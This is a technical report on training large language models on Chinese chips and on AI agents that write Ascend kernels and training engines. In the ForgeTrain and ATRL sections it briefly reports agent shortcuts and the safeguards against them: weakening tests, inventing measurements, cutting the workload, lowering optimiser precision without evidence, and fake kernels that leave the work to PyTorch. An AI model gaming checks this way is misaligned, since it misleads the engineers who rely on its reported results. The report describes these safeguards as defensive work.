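Training also requires chips to communicate and a way to split the model among them. FlagOS handles communication with its FlagCX library and splitting with Megatron-LM-FL, a version of Nvidia's Megatron training library that supports different chips through plug-ins. The release that FlagOS describes includes version 0.1.0 of Megatron-LM-FL, which is based on a release candidate of Megatron 0.15 and is much less mature than Megatron itself.

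### Evidence on speed and training

Few public comparisons exist between FlagGems and each vendor's own library. The FlagGems documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, reports the library's average speedup over PyTorch's standard operators in eager mode across several tensor shapes. It does not break the results down by chip.

An average of this kind can also be misleading. Suppose a vendor's matrix multiplication takes 0.1 milliseconds for each of three small shapes and 10 milliseconds for a large one. A Triton version that is 1.5 times as fast on the small shapes and 0.8 times as fast on the large one has an average speedup of 1.33, but it takes 12.7 milliseconds to run all four instead of 10.3. Large matrix multiplications take up much of the time in language-model training, so the results for individual shapes matter more than the average.

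FlagTree's project page charts results by chip for matrix multiplications from Qwen models. The charts cover Nvidia's H100 and chips from Hygon, Moore Threads and Enflame, another Chinese accelerator maker. The developers report gains for some matrix shapes without changes to the Triton code. They show no charts for Ascend, Cambricon or MetaX.

Yang's slides include a modest example of training on more than one make of chip. Researchers in high-energy physics, who adapt Llama models to their field through further pre-training and fine-tuning, first trained on Nvidia's A100 and have since moved to Hygon's K100-AI. The slides don't include the training speed, the number of chips or how the two versions' losses compare. The example shows that a team can move this kind of training off Nvidia, but adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a frontier model from scratch.

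### Can one language suit such different chips?

Critics can argue that a shared language hides details that determine speed. On Ascend, for example, Triton-Ascend's *GPU Triton算子迁移* recommends one program instance per physical core. Triton also accepts a GPU-style kernel with thousands of instances, and nothing in the language favours either version. The large differences in speed between platforms in *KernelGenBench* also support the objection.

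FlagTree's developers write that Triton often needs more explicit control over memory access, distributed execution and special hardware features, which they have added in Triton Language Extensions (TLE). TLE has three levels. Lite is meant to stay portable, Struct gives more control over a class of hardware, and Raw is for tuning on a specific chip. A programmer can start with an ordinary Triton kernel and use the lower levels only where the added speed is worth the extra work.

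This makes the trade-off easier to manage, but support for the lower levels again differs between chips. Struct has one version for GPU-like chips and another for specialised designs such as Ascend. FlagTree offers the GPU version for Nvidia, AMD, Moore Threads, Hygon and T-Head, so a kernel tuned at this level could in principle move between them, although the best tile sizes might differ. MetaX has only Lite so far. Ascend has its own version of Struct but not Lite, and the list of extensions does not include Cambricon. Raw is available only for Nvidia and Enflame.

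## Large training runs on Chinese chips: what their developers disclosed

Most of the public detail about large training runs on Chinese chips concerns Huawei's Ascend. Two accounts explain fairly clearly what made the runs fast, one from Huawei, which trained the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE in 2025, and one from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026. Developers of other well-known models have often left the chip, the framework or both undisclosed, which has allowed some doubtful claims to spread.

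### Pangu Ultra MoE: better software and more chips

Huawei's headline throughput gain reflects both more chips and higher MFU. According to *Pangu Ultra MoE*, the baseline processed 610,000 tokens per second at an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 NPUs. The final version processed 1.46 million tokens per second at 30.0% on about 6,000. Throughput rose by a factor of 2.39, the number of chips by 1.5 and MFU by 1.59.

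With the better software alone, 4,000 NPUs would have processed about 970,000 tokens per second, compared with about 915,000 for 6,000 NPUs running the old software. The software therefore contributed slightly more than the extra chips, and perhaps more than these figures suggest, because efficiency usually falls as a cluster grows.

Huawei also gives the cumulative gain after each group of changes. The MFU and the gain from each step in this table follow from those figures:

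| Change | MFU | Gain from this step | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9% | – | – |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 21.9% | 15.8% | Memory management |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 24.3% | 11.1% | Communication scheduling |
| Changes on the host CPUs | 28.2% | 16.0% | Launching and synchronisation |
| Fused operators | 30.0% | 6.4% | Hand-written kernels |

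Huawei's breakdown lists 6,000 NPUs for every step, but the paper elsewhere gives 4,000 for the baseline, so it is unclear whether the first row comes from a separate measurement.

Huawei's engineers recomputed only selected results, such as the keys and values in attention, rather than entire layers. They moved some other data to the host's memory during the forward pass and fetched it back shortly before the backward pass needed it.

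The communication changes mainly concern the experts. Links between servers are much slower than links within one, so the engineers send tokens in two stages. Chips in different servers first share their tokens, and each server then distributes the relevant ones among its own chips. The schedule also runs the forward pass of one micro-batch while the chips exchange data for the backward pass of another. Huawei reports that this hides 95% of the communication behind computation.

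The engineers also interleaved the pipeline, giving each of its 16 stages two groups of layers. Huawei says this cut idle time from 18.98% to 10.49%. The standard formula gives the same values for 64 micro-batches, 15 ÷ (64 + 15) and 15 ÷ (2 × 64 + 15), so Huawei probably calculated these figures rather than measuring them.

The largest single gain came from changes on the host. The engineers removed operators that forced the CPU and the NPU to wait for each other, tied processes to particular CPU cores and used TaskQueue to send operators ahead. In mixture-of-experts layers, the host cannot launch the transfer of tokens until the NPU has counted how many go to each expert and sent back the result. To keep the NPU busy during this delay, the engineers launched a long matrix multiplication first.

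A graph with static shapes would avoid that wait, and Huawei tested a way to get one, called drop-and-pad. Each expert accepts a fixed number of tokens, and the layer skips surplus tokens and fills empty places with padding. When each expert had room for 1.5 times the average load, the 718-billion-parameter model dropped about 8% of its tokens. In a smaller test model with 256 experts, the training loss was about 0.017 higher than without dropping. Huawei decided to process every token and accept shapes that change from batch to batch. A better compiler could reduce the slowdown from changing shapes, but making them static would require changing the model.

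The fused operators brought the smallest gain, 6.4%. One adds the gradients of the expert weights to the running total as part of the matrix multiplication that computes them. Two others speed up the reordering of tokens before and after the experts. The Pangu team already had fused kernels for attention and normalisation from an earlier model, so the run depended on hand-written code more than this gain suggests.

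Another change moved experts between chips based on each expert's predicted load. Huawei attributes a 10% relative gain in MFU to this change but does not list it as a separate step.

Huawei also chose the model's shape to suit the chip before training began. Its engineers simulated about 10,000 configurations and settled on 61 layers with a width of 7,680. In the simulation, this model trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. The engineers recommend dimensions that are multiples of 256, so that matrices still divide evenly into the cube unit's 16×16 tiles after they are split across several chips. The simulator was reasonably accurate, predicting 15.49 seconds for a step that took 17.20 on the real cluster. The speedup from this design is in addition to the rise from 18.9% to 30.0%, assuming the baseline used the same model.

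The run used the PyTorch-based Megatron library with MindSpeed, which adapts Megatron to Ascend chips. A graph compiler did not perform any of the four steps.

Huawei's MFU figure of 30.0% is useful for comparing versions of the same run but less so for comparing this run with others. Pangu Ultra MoE has 39 billion active parameters, so at 6 operations per active parameter per token, its throughput comes to about 57 TFLOP/s per NPU. That is 30% of 190 TFLOP/s, about half the peak that Sun and colleagues assume for one die of the later 910C. Huawei must have counted much other arithmetic, such as attention, or assumed a lower peak.

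### SLAI T-Rex: post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro

The Shenzhen institute's engineers could change only how the model ran, because DeepSeek had already fixed its architecture. *SLAI T-Rex* describes post-training all of the model's parameters on a CloudMatrix384, Huawei's system of 384 closely linked Ascend 910C chips. The model was trained first on more text about operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and transport, and then on worked examples. Its average score on four benchmarks in the field rose from 70.16% to 77.33%, which is good evidence that the training worked correctly as well as quickly.

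Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) rose from 11.67% with an open-source recipe to 34.22%, which is 2.93 times as high. The gain is large partly because the open-source recipe was so slow. Sun and colleagues reached 19.1% on the same type of chip, though with a different mixture-of-experts model.

Profiling showed that communication took up 52.2% of the time the NPUs spent in kernels:

| Source of communication | Share of communication time | Share of all kernel time |
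|---|---|---|
| Combining partial results and gradients | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Passing data between pipeline stages | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | 14.5% | 7.6% |
| Other | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Much of the first item came from tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix among several chips. The chips must combine their partial results in every layer. The original set-up split matrices among four chips because each has only 64 GB of memory. The engineers reduced this to two for the attention layers and kept every expert whole.

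The profile also affected the choice of pipeline schedule. The engineers chose an interleaved schedule like Pangu's because it reduces the time that stages spend waiting for each other. DeepSeek's own schedule, DualPipe, hides the time spent sending tokens to experts behind computation, but the CloudMatrix384's fast links had already left little of that time to hide. A later version, DualPipeV, would also have roughly doubled the memory needed for parameters and gradients, and the NPUs were already using up to 54.6 GB.

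The engineers ran into the same delay as Huawei before the transfer of tokens, and handled it similarly. DeepSeek's model has a shared expert that processes every token regardless of routing, so the NPU now runs this expert while it waits for the token counts.

To save NPU memory, the developers kept the optimiser's data on the host. The NPU updates one part of the parameters while it fetches the data for the next part and returns the data for the previous one. The freed memory can hold more intermediate results, which reduces recomputation.

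The rest of the work was on kernels. One profiled step launched 206,503 kernels, not counting communication, because PyTorch ran the model in eager mode. More than half finished in under 20 microseconds, but these short kernels took only 2.2% of the computing time. Unnecessary data movement was the bigger problem. Kernels on the vector cores took 36.5% of the time, and they spent far more of it loading and storing numbers than calculating.

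Some of this traffic came from a single Python expression, x.float(), which converts 16-bit numbers to 32 bits. The code for the model's hyper-connections called it before several operations, each of which then had to move twice as much data. The largest conversion took 222 milliseconds per step. In the new kernels, the vector core loads 16-bit numbers and converts them internally, so the sums keep their 32-bit precision without the extra traffic.

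The engineers also rewrote the rotary embedding, which encodes each token's position for attention. The original code wrote the rotated values into a slice of a larger tensor, which PyTorch turned into a chain of fills, copies and additions in the backward pass. The new operator avoids these operations by returning the whole row. The GPU compiler in *TrainBridge* removed similar copies automatically, so a mature graph compiler could probably do this part of T-Rex's manual optimization.

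The largest kernel, the backward pass of sparse attention, would be much harder for a compiler to improve. It took 16.86% of the computing time, most of it spent collecting scattered keys and values. An AI agent made the kernel up to 1.24 times faster, which would reduce total computing time by about 3%. The engineers rewrote Triton kernels in Ascend C, and the new versions keep intermediate results in the vector cores' buffers.

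Removing all communication would only about halve the kernel time, so the rest of the 2.93-fold gain had to come from faster computation and less idle time. The final MFU is higher than Pangu's, but the two runs used different models and different chip generations. A post-training run is also a weaker test of reliability than months of pre-training.

### LongCat-2.0: 50,000 unnamed chips

The largest disclosed training run on Chinese chips produced LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released on June 30, 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, matching DeepSeek's flagship in size, according to Shen (2026), *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. About 48 billion parameters are active for each token. Meituan pre-trained it from scratch on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips and did not name the chipmaker, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan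 says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. In the model card, *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan refers only to "AI ASIC superpods", where ASIC is a general term for a chip built for a particular purpose.

Meituan very probably trained LongCat-2.0 on Huawei chips. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, lists the handling of HCCL errors among Meituan's improvements, and HCCL is Huawei's communication library. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's account, reports that users have inferred from the same detail that the chip was the Ascend 910C.

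The hardware details also fit. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* describes superpods of up to 48 machines, with less memory per chip than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800. A CloudMatrix384 has 48 servers with eight 910C chips each, and each NPU has 64 GB. These similarities are not confirmation from Meituan. These accounts also don't name the training framework.

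Meituan's figures for the length of the run are consistent with each other. The model card lists more than 35 trillion tokens and "millions of accelerator-hours". 杨 reports a steady rate of over 1 trillion tokens a day, at which 35 trillion tokens would take about 35 days. According to Tabbit's summary, the run lasted more than a month. Running 50,000 chips for 35 days comes to 42 million accelerator-hours.

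The efficiency is harder to establish because Meituan reports raising model FLOPs utilization (MFU) by a factor of 1.5 without giving the starting figure. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, by xyzlabs, cites an article that puts the final MFU at over 30%.

A rough calculation gives a lower MFU. Training a model with 48 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens a day takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 67 TFLOP/s for each of the 50,000 "cards". This is 19% of peak if a card is one 910C die, or just over 9% if it contains two. The true rate may have been well above 1 trillion tokens a day, and the calculation leaves out attention. Pangu's figures show a similar gap, with 57 TFLOP/s per NPU counted as 30% MFU. Developers on Ascend may be using a more generous definition of MFU than the basic formula.

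LongCat-2.0 provides better evidence on reliability. With 50,000 chips, some piece of hardware is almost always failing. Meituan's team automated fault detection and recovery, and made it possible to add or remove chips during the run. According to 杨, these changes cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. According to the model card, training never went so wrong that the team had to return to an earlier checkpoint. No outside group has verified these figures.

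Errors that do not stop a training run can be worse than crashes. To detect them, Meituan's engineers wrote deterministic kernels, which produce the same bits each time they process the same input, so any difference between two runs of the same step means something is faulty. On the domestic chips, these kernels were at first 20 to 70 times slower than ordinary ones, according to BestHub's *Beyond DeepSeek V4*. The team rewrote an operator called FAG, probably the backward pass of attention, and cut the slowdown to about 5%. For operators that write to scattered positions, spreading the work over all the chip's cores made the deterministic versions tens of times faster.

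Tabbit credits the superpods with about 30% more pre-training throughput. The team also added a sixth form of parallelism to the usual five, to divide an unusually large embedding table of 135 billion parameters for short sequences of tokens among the chips.

Looking up an entry in the table takes almost no arithmetic, and BestHub explains that moving parameters from the experts to the table reduces traffic between chips. The model also has zero-computation experts, which return a token unchanged. Simple tokens can therefore skip some of the work, so the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion.

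The published descriptions of the run attribute none of the training gains to a graph compiler. They mention a "super kernel" that reduces launch overhead, but only for inference. According to 王, in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*, Meituan had been adapting its software to domestic chips since 2023, so the run followed about three years of preparation.

### GLM-5 and the claim that Zhipu trained it on Ascend

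The technical report on GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, does not support press accounts that the model was trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. In the report, *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu and Tsinghua University describe a "full-stack" adaptation to chips from seven companies: Huawei, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. The details they give are all about running the finished model.

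Their example is an Ascend server, the Atlas 800T A3. To fit the model onto one machine, the engineers compressed the expert weights to 4 bits and most other weights to 8. They wrote fused kernels for sparse attention, combined 13 small operators into one, and adapted the inference engines vLLM-Ascend and SGLang. This part of the report does not mention a backward pass, an optimiser or a training cluster.

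The sections on training infrastructure do not name a chip, but other passages suggest that it was not an Ascend. During reinforcement learning, the researchers compared ways of selecting the most relevant earlier tokens for sparse attention. With the CUDA and TileLang versions, whose results could vary slightly from run to run, the model deteriorated sharply after a few steps. PyTorch's standard function was slightly slower but gave consistent results, so they used that. An Ascend chip cannot run the CUDA version. CUDA source code can be compiled for some other Chinese chips, so the comparison does not prove that the hardware came from Nvidia.

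During reinforcement learning, GLM-5 also generated its answers in 8-bit floating point. Huawei first supported that format natively in the Ascend 950, while the large Ascend runs known from that period used the 910 series. The report's many references to "GPUs" are weaker evidence, since it also calls the seven domestic platforms "Chinese GPU ecosystems".

The confusion may come partly from the word "full-stack" and partly from a different model. In January 2026, Zhipu and Huawei announced that they had trained GLM-Image, an image generator much smaller than GLM-5, on Ascend servers with MindSpore. GLM-5 runs on many Chinese chips, but unless Zhipu publishes more, its pre-training and mid-training on 28.5 trillion tokens are not evidence that frontier training has moved to Ascend.

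### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance released Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, in August 2025 and said it had pre-trained the model on 12 trillion tokens. The model card does not name the chip or the training framework, so readers cannot tell from it whether any of the training ran on Chinese hardware.

The evidence for Alibaba is more direct, but it comes from unnamed sources. In September 2025, The Information cited people with direct knowledge who said Alibaba had been using its own chips to train smaller models since early that year. Alibaba still relied on Nvidia for its most advanced models.

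Because T-Head's compiler accepts most CUDA code, moving a small training program to Alibaba's chips should be easier than moving it to Ascend. But the report omitted the MFU, cluster size and framework, so nobody outside the company can judge how well the compiler performs in training. Training a small model also avoids many of the communication problems that took up much of the effort in the Pangu and T-Rex projects.

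### DeepSeek's failed run and what followed

The best-known failure is DeepSeek's. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its R1 model in January. DeepSeek tried to train the successor, R2, on Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Ascend for inference. According to the newspaper, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek did not launch R2 in May as planned.

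The newspaper based its account on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei appears to have published its own account. It is therefore unknown how many chips DeepSeek used, how far the run got, or whether a kernel, the communication library or the hardware caused the problem. People in the industry told the newspaper that Chinese chips were unstable and had slower connections between chips and weaker software. Meituan's later work on fault recovery and deterministic kernels dealt with problems of this kind.

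Huawei had reported Pangu's 30.0% MFU a few months before the article appeared, so Ascend could already support a large training run. But Huawei's engineers knew the chip well and had designed the model around it, whereas DeepSeek was trying to move to Ascend an architecture and kernels it had developed for Nvidia chips.

Huawei has since said that part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two main V4 models, ran on Ascend. This claim comes from the chip's maker, and "part" could mean anything from a short stage of post-training to a large share of the pre-training. The Ascend results in DeepSeek's own V4 report are for a fused expert kernel on inference workloads.

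The software has improved, and DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its main libraries in September 2026. The Shenzhen institute had already trained all the parameters of V4-Pro on the 910C in July, but only after replacing many kernels and reorganising the communication. China Telecom and Meituan have also pre-trained their own large models on Chinese chips. These runs make it unlikely that a basic hardware limit caused the failure in 2025. DeepSeek has not yet published an account of pre-training a frontier model entirely on Ascend.

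## AI agents that write kernels and training engines for Ascend

Engineers achieved much of the speed of the Pangu and T-Rex runs by rewriting kernels, launch code and communication schedules for Ascend. AI agents, language models that can edit files and run commands, can now do some of this work. Instead of relying on a portable compiler, developers can have an agent write new code for each chip and test it against a program that already gives the right answers. QiMeng-Xpiler does this for single CUDA kernels on Cambricon's chips, and newer projects attempt whole training programs.

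### ForgeTrain: first match the reference, then beat it

In *ForgeTrain*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an agent write complete training engines from an empty repository, each for one model on one type of chip. They argue that a general library such as Megatron gives up some optimizations to stay flexible. For example, overlapping communication with computation requires a single hardware queue for tensor parallelism but several for expert parallelism, so a mixture-of-experts model that uses both has to drop one of the overlaps. An engine written for a single model can set the order of these operations explicitly and keep both.

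The agent first runs a trusted framework as the reference, using Megatron on Nvidia chips and MindSpeed or plain PyTorch on Ascend. It records the run's activations, gradients, optimiser states and communication pattern. It also writes tests for the new engine, and the system then locks the tests so that the agent cannot weaken them.

In the first stage, the new engine must reproduce every recorded tensor exactly. For a 130-million-parameter model on Ascend, this meant matching 128 tensors from the forward pass and 237 from the backward pass. A similar loss curve would be weaker evidence, because two errors can cancel out and some kernels fail only on unusual inputs. Exact matching also shows where an error is, and would probably have caught the weight-decay difference that China Telecom found when it moved a model to MindSpore. The engine is still slow at this stage, and one version for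 eight GPUs ran at about 80% of Megatron's speed.

In the second stage, the agent can fuse operators, add numbers in a different order and overlap more communication. These changes alter the last digits of the results, so the system now checks training quality instead. It tests each change in a real training run that measures loss and throughput, then adds the change to the engine if it passes and undoes it otherwise. A second agent looks for cheating, such as invented measurements or a reduced workload.

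Two tests on the H100 suggest that both stages matter. In the first, He and colleagues removed the whole set-up, and the agent switched the optimiser from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers to gain speed, with no evidence that the model would still train as well. In the second, they removed only the quality criterion. The agent kept treating exact agreement as a requirement, and MFU stayed near 37%, compared with 46.1% for the full system.

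### How far the H100 and Ascend results compare

| Model and chips | Reference framework | MFU of the reference | MFU of the new engine | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, 2 H100s | Megatron | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| MiniCPM5-1B, 2 Ascend 910s | MindSpeed | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |
| MiniCPM5-1B, 32 Ascend 910s | MindSpeed | 33.6% | 37.0% | 10.1% |
| MiniCPM5-130M, 2 Ascend 910s | PyTorch | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |

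With two chips, the new engines cut the MFU gap between the platforms from 8.3 to 4.4 percentage points. Software probably caused a good part of the original gap, and MindSpeed seems to have left more room for improvement than Megatron.

The chips still differ greatly in speed. An MFU of 50.8% on an H100 is about 502 TFLOP/s. He and colleagues say only that the Huawei chip is an Ascend 910, which comes in several versions. If its peak is 353 TFLOP/s, the figure Sun and colleagues use for one die of a 910C, then an MFU of 46.4% would be about 164 TFLOP/s, about a third of the H100's speed.

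The micro-batch sizes also differed. Each chip processed 40 sequences per step, but the H100 did so in 10 micro-batches of four and the Ascend chip in 20 of two. Smaller micro-batches mean smaller matrices and more kernel launches, which tends to lower MFU. The Ascend baseline is also somewhat uncertain, because He and colleagues could not confirm that MindSpeed's throughput log counts operations the way they do. If it doesn't, part of the 15.5% gain may come from the difference in counting.

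A model of this size fits on one chip, so the engine did not need tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism. In T-Rex, communication took more than half of the kernel time, and a two-chip test avoids most of that communication. The 32-chip run is more realistic, but it still used only data parallelism, in which every chip runs the same model on different data. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the engine for that run, and the two-chip test may have used a different engine, so scale alone may not explain the lower MFU.

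The larger run is good evidence that the new engine trains correctly. The new engine and MindSpeed each trained a model for 48,000 steps from the same checkpoint, and the final losses differed by only 0.0001. The benchmark scores differed more. The new engine's model scored higher on four of eight tests and lower on the other four, and averaged 38.2 to the MindSpeed model's 38.9. It was furthest behind on a reasoning test, by 4.7 points, and on school mathematics, by 4.3. One pair of runs isn't enough to tell whether these differences are due to chance.

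Several of the agent's changes on Ascend resemble the work of a graph compiler. It wrote the backward pass as a fixed list of operations, so PyTorch no longer has to record the operators at every step. It also grouped matrices of the same shape in the Muon optimiser, which cut kernel launches from about 2,500 to 60. For matrix multiplication, it wrote 15 Ascend C kernels with the matrix sizes built in. GE can also specialise kernels for fixed shapes, but it repeats this automatically when the model changes, whereas the agent's kernels have to be replaced for a model with a different width. He and colleagues have not yet tested ForgeTrain on larger models or shown how to maintain such an engine.

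### Why language models find Ascend harder than CUDA

In *MultiKernelBench*, a benchmark that covers several platforms, language models had one attempt at each kernel. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AscendOptimizer*, cite these shares of correct results:

| Model | CUDA | Ascend C |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.2% | 0.7% |

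These models date from 2025, and newer ones do much better, especially when they write Triton and can test their code. But the causes of the gap remain. Developers have published far less Ascend C than CUDA code, so models are trained on few examples of it. Ascend C also requires the programmer to manage buffers, alignment and queues, and a small change to the tile sizes can make a fast kernel invalid.

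Models have similar trouble with AMD's NPUs. Gao and colleagues cite a test of 102 kernels in which leading models averaged about 10% on a measure of how well their code used vector instructions.

Practice alone may not teach an agent enough about Ascend. *Beyond Experience* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent rarely tries a mechanism it has never heard of, so it can't learn about that mechanism from its own attempts. The paper's agent searches Huawei's documentation, header files and existing operators at every step. On 53 Ascend C operators it scored 71.39, 11.6% higher than an agent that learned by reflecting on its earlier attempts.

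### Three methods for writing kernels

*AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has a language model first write each kernel in a simpler language that resembles Triton. There, the model chooses the number of cores, the tile sizes and the buffers, and marks which steps copy data in, compute, and copy data out. It then translates the program into Ascend C in up to four passes. The first three produce the host code, the set-up and the computation, and the last adds padding where the hardware needs it. After each pass, the model compiles the code and fixes any errors. A conventional compiler also lowers a program in steps like these, but it uses fixed rules instead of a language model.

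Wu and colleagues instead improve operators that already work. Their agent takes a good kernel and removes one optimisation at a time. If the kernel still gives correct results but runs more slowly, the agent saves that optimisation as a lesson for other kernels. In an operator that limits numbers to a given range, for example, handling the last partial block inside the main loop cut the time from 75 to 56 microseconds. The same idea cut the time of an unrelated image-enlarging operator from 156 to 145 microseconds. Without the lesson, the model reached that time in only one of 100 attempts, even with an exact description of the bottleneck. Adding Huawei's best-practice guide did not raise the success rate.

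Once the kernel is faster, the agent tries different tile sizes and other host settings on the chip itself. Each operator gets 230 trials in total at about two minutes each, which takes nearly eight hours.

*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) describes ATRL, a method that trains Qwen3.6-35B to write Triton kernels for Ascend. A kernel earns 0.90 points for passing every test and up to 0.40 more for speed, with the maximum awarded at a twofold speedup. An incorrect kernel earns nothing for speed.

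When an attempt becomes too long for the model to process, the model replaces the history with a summary, and these summaries divide the attempt into segments. Each segment's reward is the average of the final score and the change in score during that segment. Suppose the final score is 1.0. A segment that raised the score from 0.2 to 0.9 gets (1.0 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.85, while one that lowered it from 0.9 to 0.6 gets (1.0 − 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.35. The model can therefore learn which edits helped, even within a successful attempt.

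| Method | Tasks | Correct kernels | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AscendCraft | 52 single operators from *MultiKernelBench* | 90.4% | 46.2% at least match eager PyTorch |
| AscendOptimizer | 101 existing Ascend C operators from Huawei's repository | All correct at the start | 1.21 times the original on average; 53.5% became faster |
| ATRL | 250 KernelBench tasks | 118 (47%) | 30 (12%) faster than eager PyTorch |
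| ATRL | 95 NPUKernelBench tasks | 68 (72%) | 28 (29%) faster than eager PyTorch |

The methods can't be ranked by these percentages because their tasks and baselines differ. AscendCraft's tasks leave out matrix multiplication and convolution, which need the cube unit and a more complicated programming interface. Its results also depend heavily on the type of operator. All five optimiser kernels ran at least as fast as eager PyTorch. The five reduction kernels were all correct, but none reached 80% of eager PyTorch's speed.

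Wen and colleagues also used AscendCraft to produce kernels useful for training, covering one step of DeepSeek's hyper-connections and the matching backward step. The kernels ran 6.6 and 3.0 times faster than eager PyTorch. A developer working with a language model then raised the speedups to as much as 15.9 and 7.2 times within a day. China Telecom and Huawei engineers had written similar fused kernels by hand for Xing 4.

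AscendOptimizer's speedups varied widely between operators. The 13 most complex operators became 1.89 times faster on average, but only 19 of all 101 improved by more than 20%.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, ATRL improved correctness more than speed. It produced 118 correct kernels on KernelBench instead of 87, but only 30 fast ones instead of 28. Better tools gave much of the same improvement without training. In a separate comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave the untrained model step-by-step test results and a library of Ascend documentation, and it solved 71 of the 100 easiest KernelBench tasks and 34 of the next 100, nearly the same as ATRL's 73 and 35. Training helped more on NPUKernelBench, where the trained model wrote 68 correct kernels and the untrained one wrote 51.

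A model can score well on the tests without writing a real kernel, so Zhou and colleagues reject programs that define a kernel and never call it, leave the main calculation to PyTorch, or only copy data. They also use stricter numerical limits than earlier benchmarks, which accepted some incorrect kernels.

Improving kernels that engineers already use is harder than beating eager PyTorch. *AscendGYM* (2026), a benchmark from the institute behind T-Rex, takes its kernels and tensor shapes from real training and inference programs. On the first 17 tasks, about 70% of the combinations of model and agent software averaged a speedup below 1.2×. One task is a normalisation kernel that accounts for 8.77% of computing time when a small Qwen model processes a prompt. Making that kernel 1.2 times faster would save only about 1.5% of the total.

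### What compiler diagnostics add

A profiler shows which part of a kernel is slow, but often not why. Chen and colleagues at Huawei sped up 37 Triton kernels with an agent that can investigate in four steps. It first tries known patterns, then profiles the kernel, examines the compiler's IR, and finally reads the compiler's source code.

The kernel for the two largest expert scores, described earlier, is an example of how this helps. Profiling showed that the scalar unit was busy 26% of the time, which suggested several possible fixes. One was to find the maximum, hide every score equal to it and search again, but this gave wrong answers when two scores tied. In the IR, 26 synchronisation operations came from the search for the maximum's position, and the compiler's source showed why Ascend needs them. The agent then changed the kernel to calculate the largest sum of any two different entries,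 which gives the same answer, even for ties, without finding positions.

Such cases were rare. Of the 37 best versions, 33 came from known patterns and four from profiling. The agent examined the IR for only three kernels and the compiler's source for four. Neither step directly produced a best version, and they were more useful for explaining failures. For example, the agent learned from the compiler's source why several promising rewrites of a padding operator had made the kernel slower, so it kept its simpler version. Chen and colleagues did not run the agent without these two steps, so the steps' contribution to the average speedup is unknown.

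The optimised kernels ran on average 2.60 times as fast as PyTorch's Ascend operators across the 35 operators that were compared. But in the simpler group the median was 0.87 times as fast, so more than half of that group's Triton kernels were still slower than Huawei's library.

A compiler for a different chip can also guide an agent. *TrainBridge*, by Chen and colleagues, compares an agent that uses the compiled GPU program as a guide with an ordinary coding agent. Each had 12 hours to speed up the small GPT-2 training program. Over three attempts, the ordinary agent reached an average of 419 seconds and the guided agent 283. An agent with Ascend profiling but no GPU evidence reached about 334 seconds in a single attempt. Nvidia's mature compiler software therefore saved the agent a lot of searching, even though none of the generated GPU code could run on Ascend.

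### What agents still need from compilers and frameworks

The best evidence that agents could replace compilers comes from work on Nvidia chips. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra translate Triton kernels into Nvidia's PTX without Triton's compiler. The resulting kernels ran at 0.83 to 3.34 times the speed of carefully tuned Triton. Simple kernels usually cost less than $1.50 in model fees, while convolutions and matrix multiplications cost roughly $5 to $12. Newer models are also getting closer to Triton's speed on difficult kernels. On one 16-bit matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4 reached 73% of Triton's speed and GPT-6 Astra matched Triton.

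Costa and colleagues suggest that this approach could be especially attractive for new chips, where building an optimising compiler would cost more. That seems plausible for Ascend, whose compilers still miss many optimisations. But their agent started from Triton source code, which defined the calculation and provided correct answers to check against and a speed to beat. It also relied on Nvidia's assembler, profiler and public documentation of PTX. Huawei's BiSheng back end was still closed in April 2026, so an outside team would find it harder to bypass the compiler on Ascend.

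The Ascend projects all keep much of the existing software. ForgeTrain's engines use CANN and torch_npu, and its agent needs MindSpeed or PyTorch as a reference for correct training. AscendCraft and AscendOptimizer produce Ascend C, which Huawei's compiler turns into machine code. ATRL's kernels depend on Triton-Ascend. The agent in *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) calls CANN's debugging and profiling tools when a kernel fails or runs slowly.

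Agents can remove the need for the same source code to run well on every chip. A team could keep one simple, correct version of its model and have agents write a fast version for each accelerator. The simple version still has to run somewhere, and if the model uses a new operator, someone has to define what that operator should compute before an agent can optimise it.

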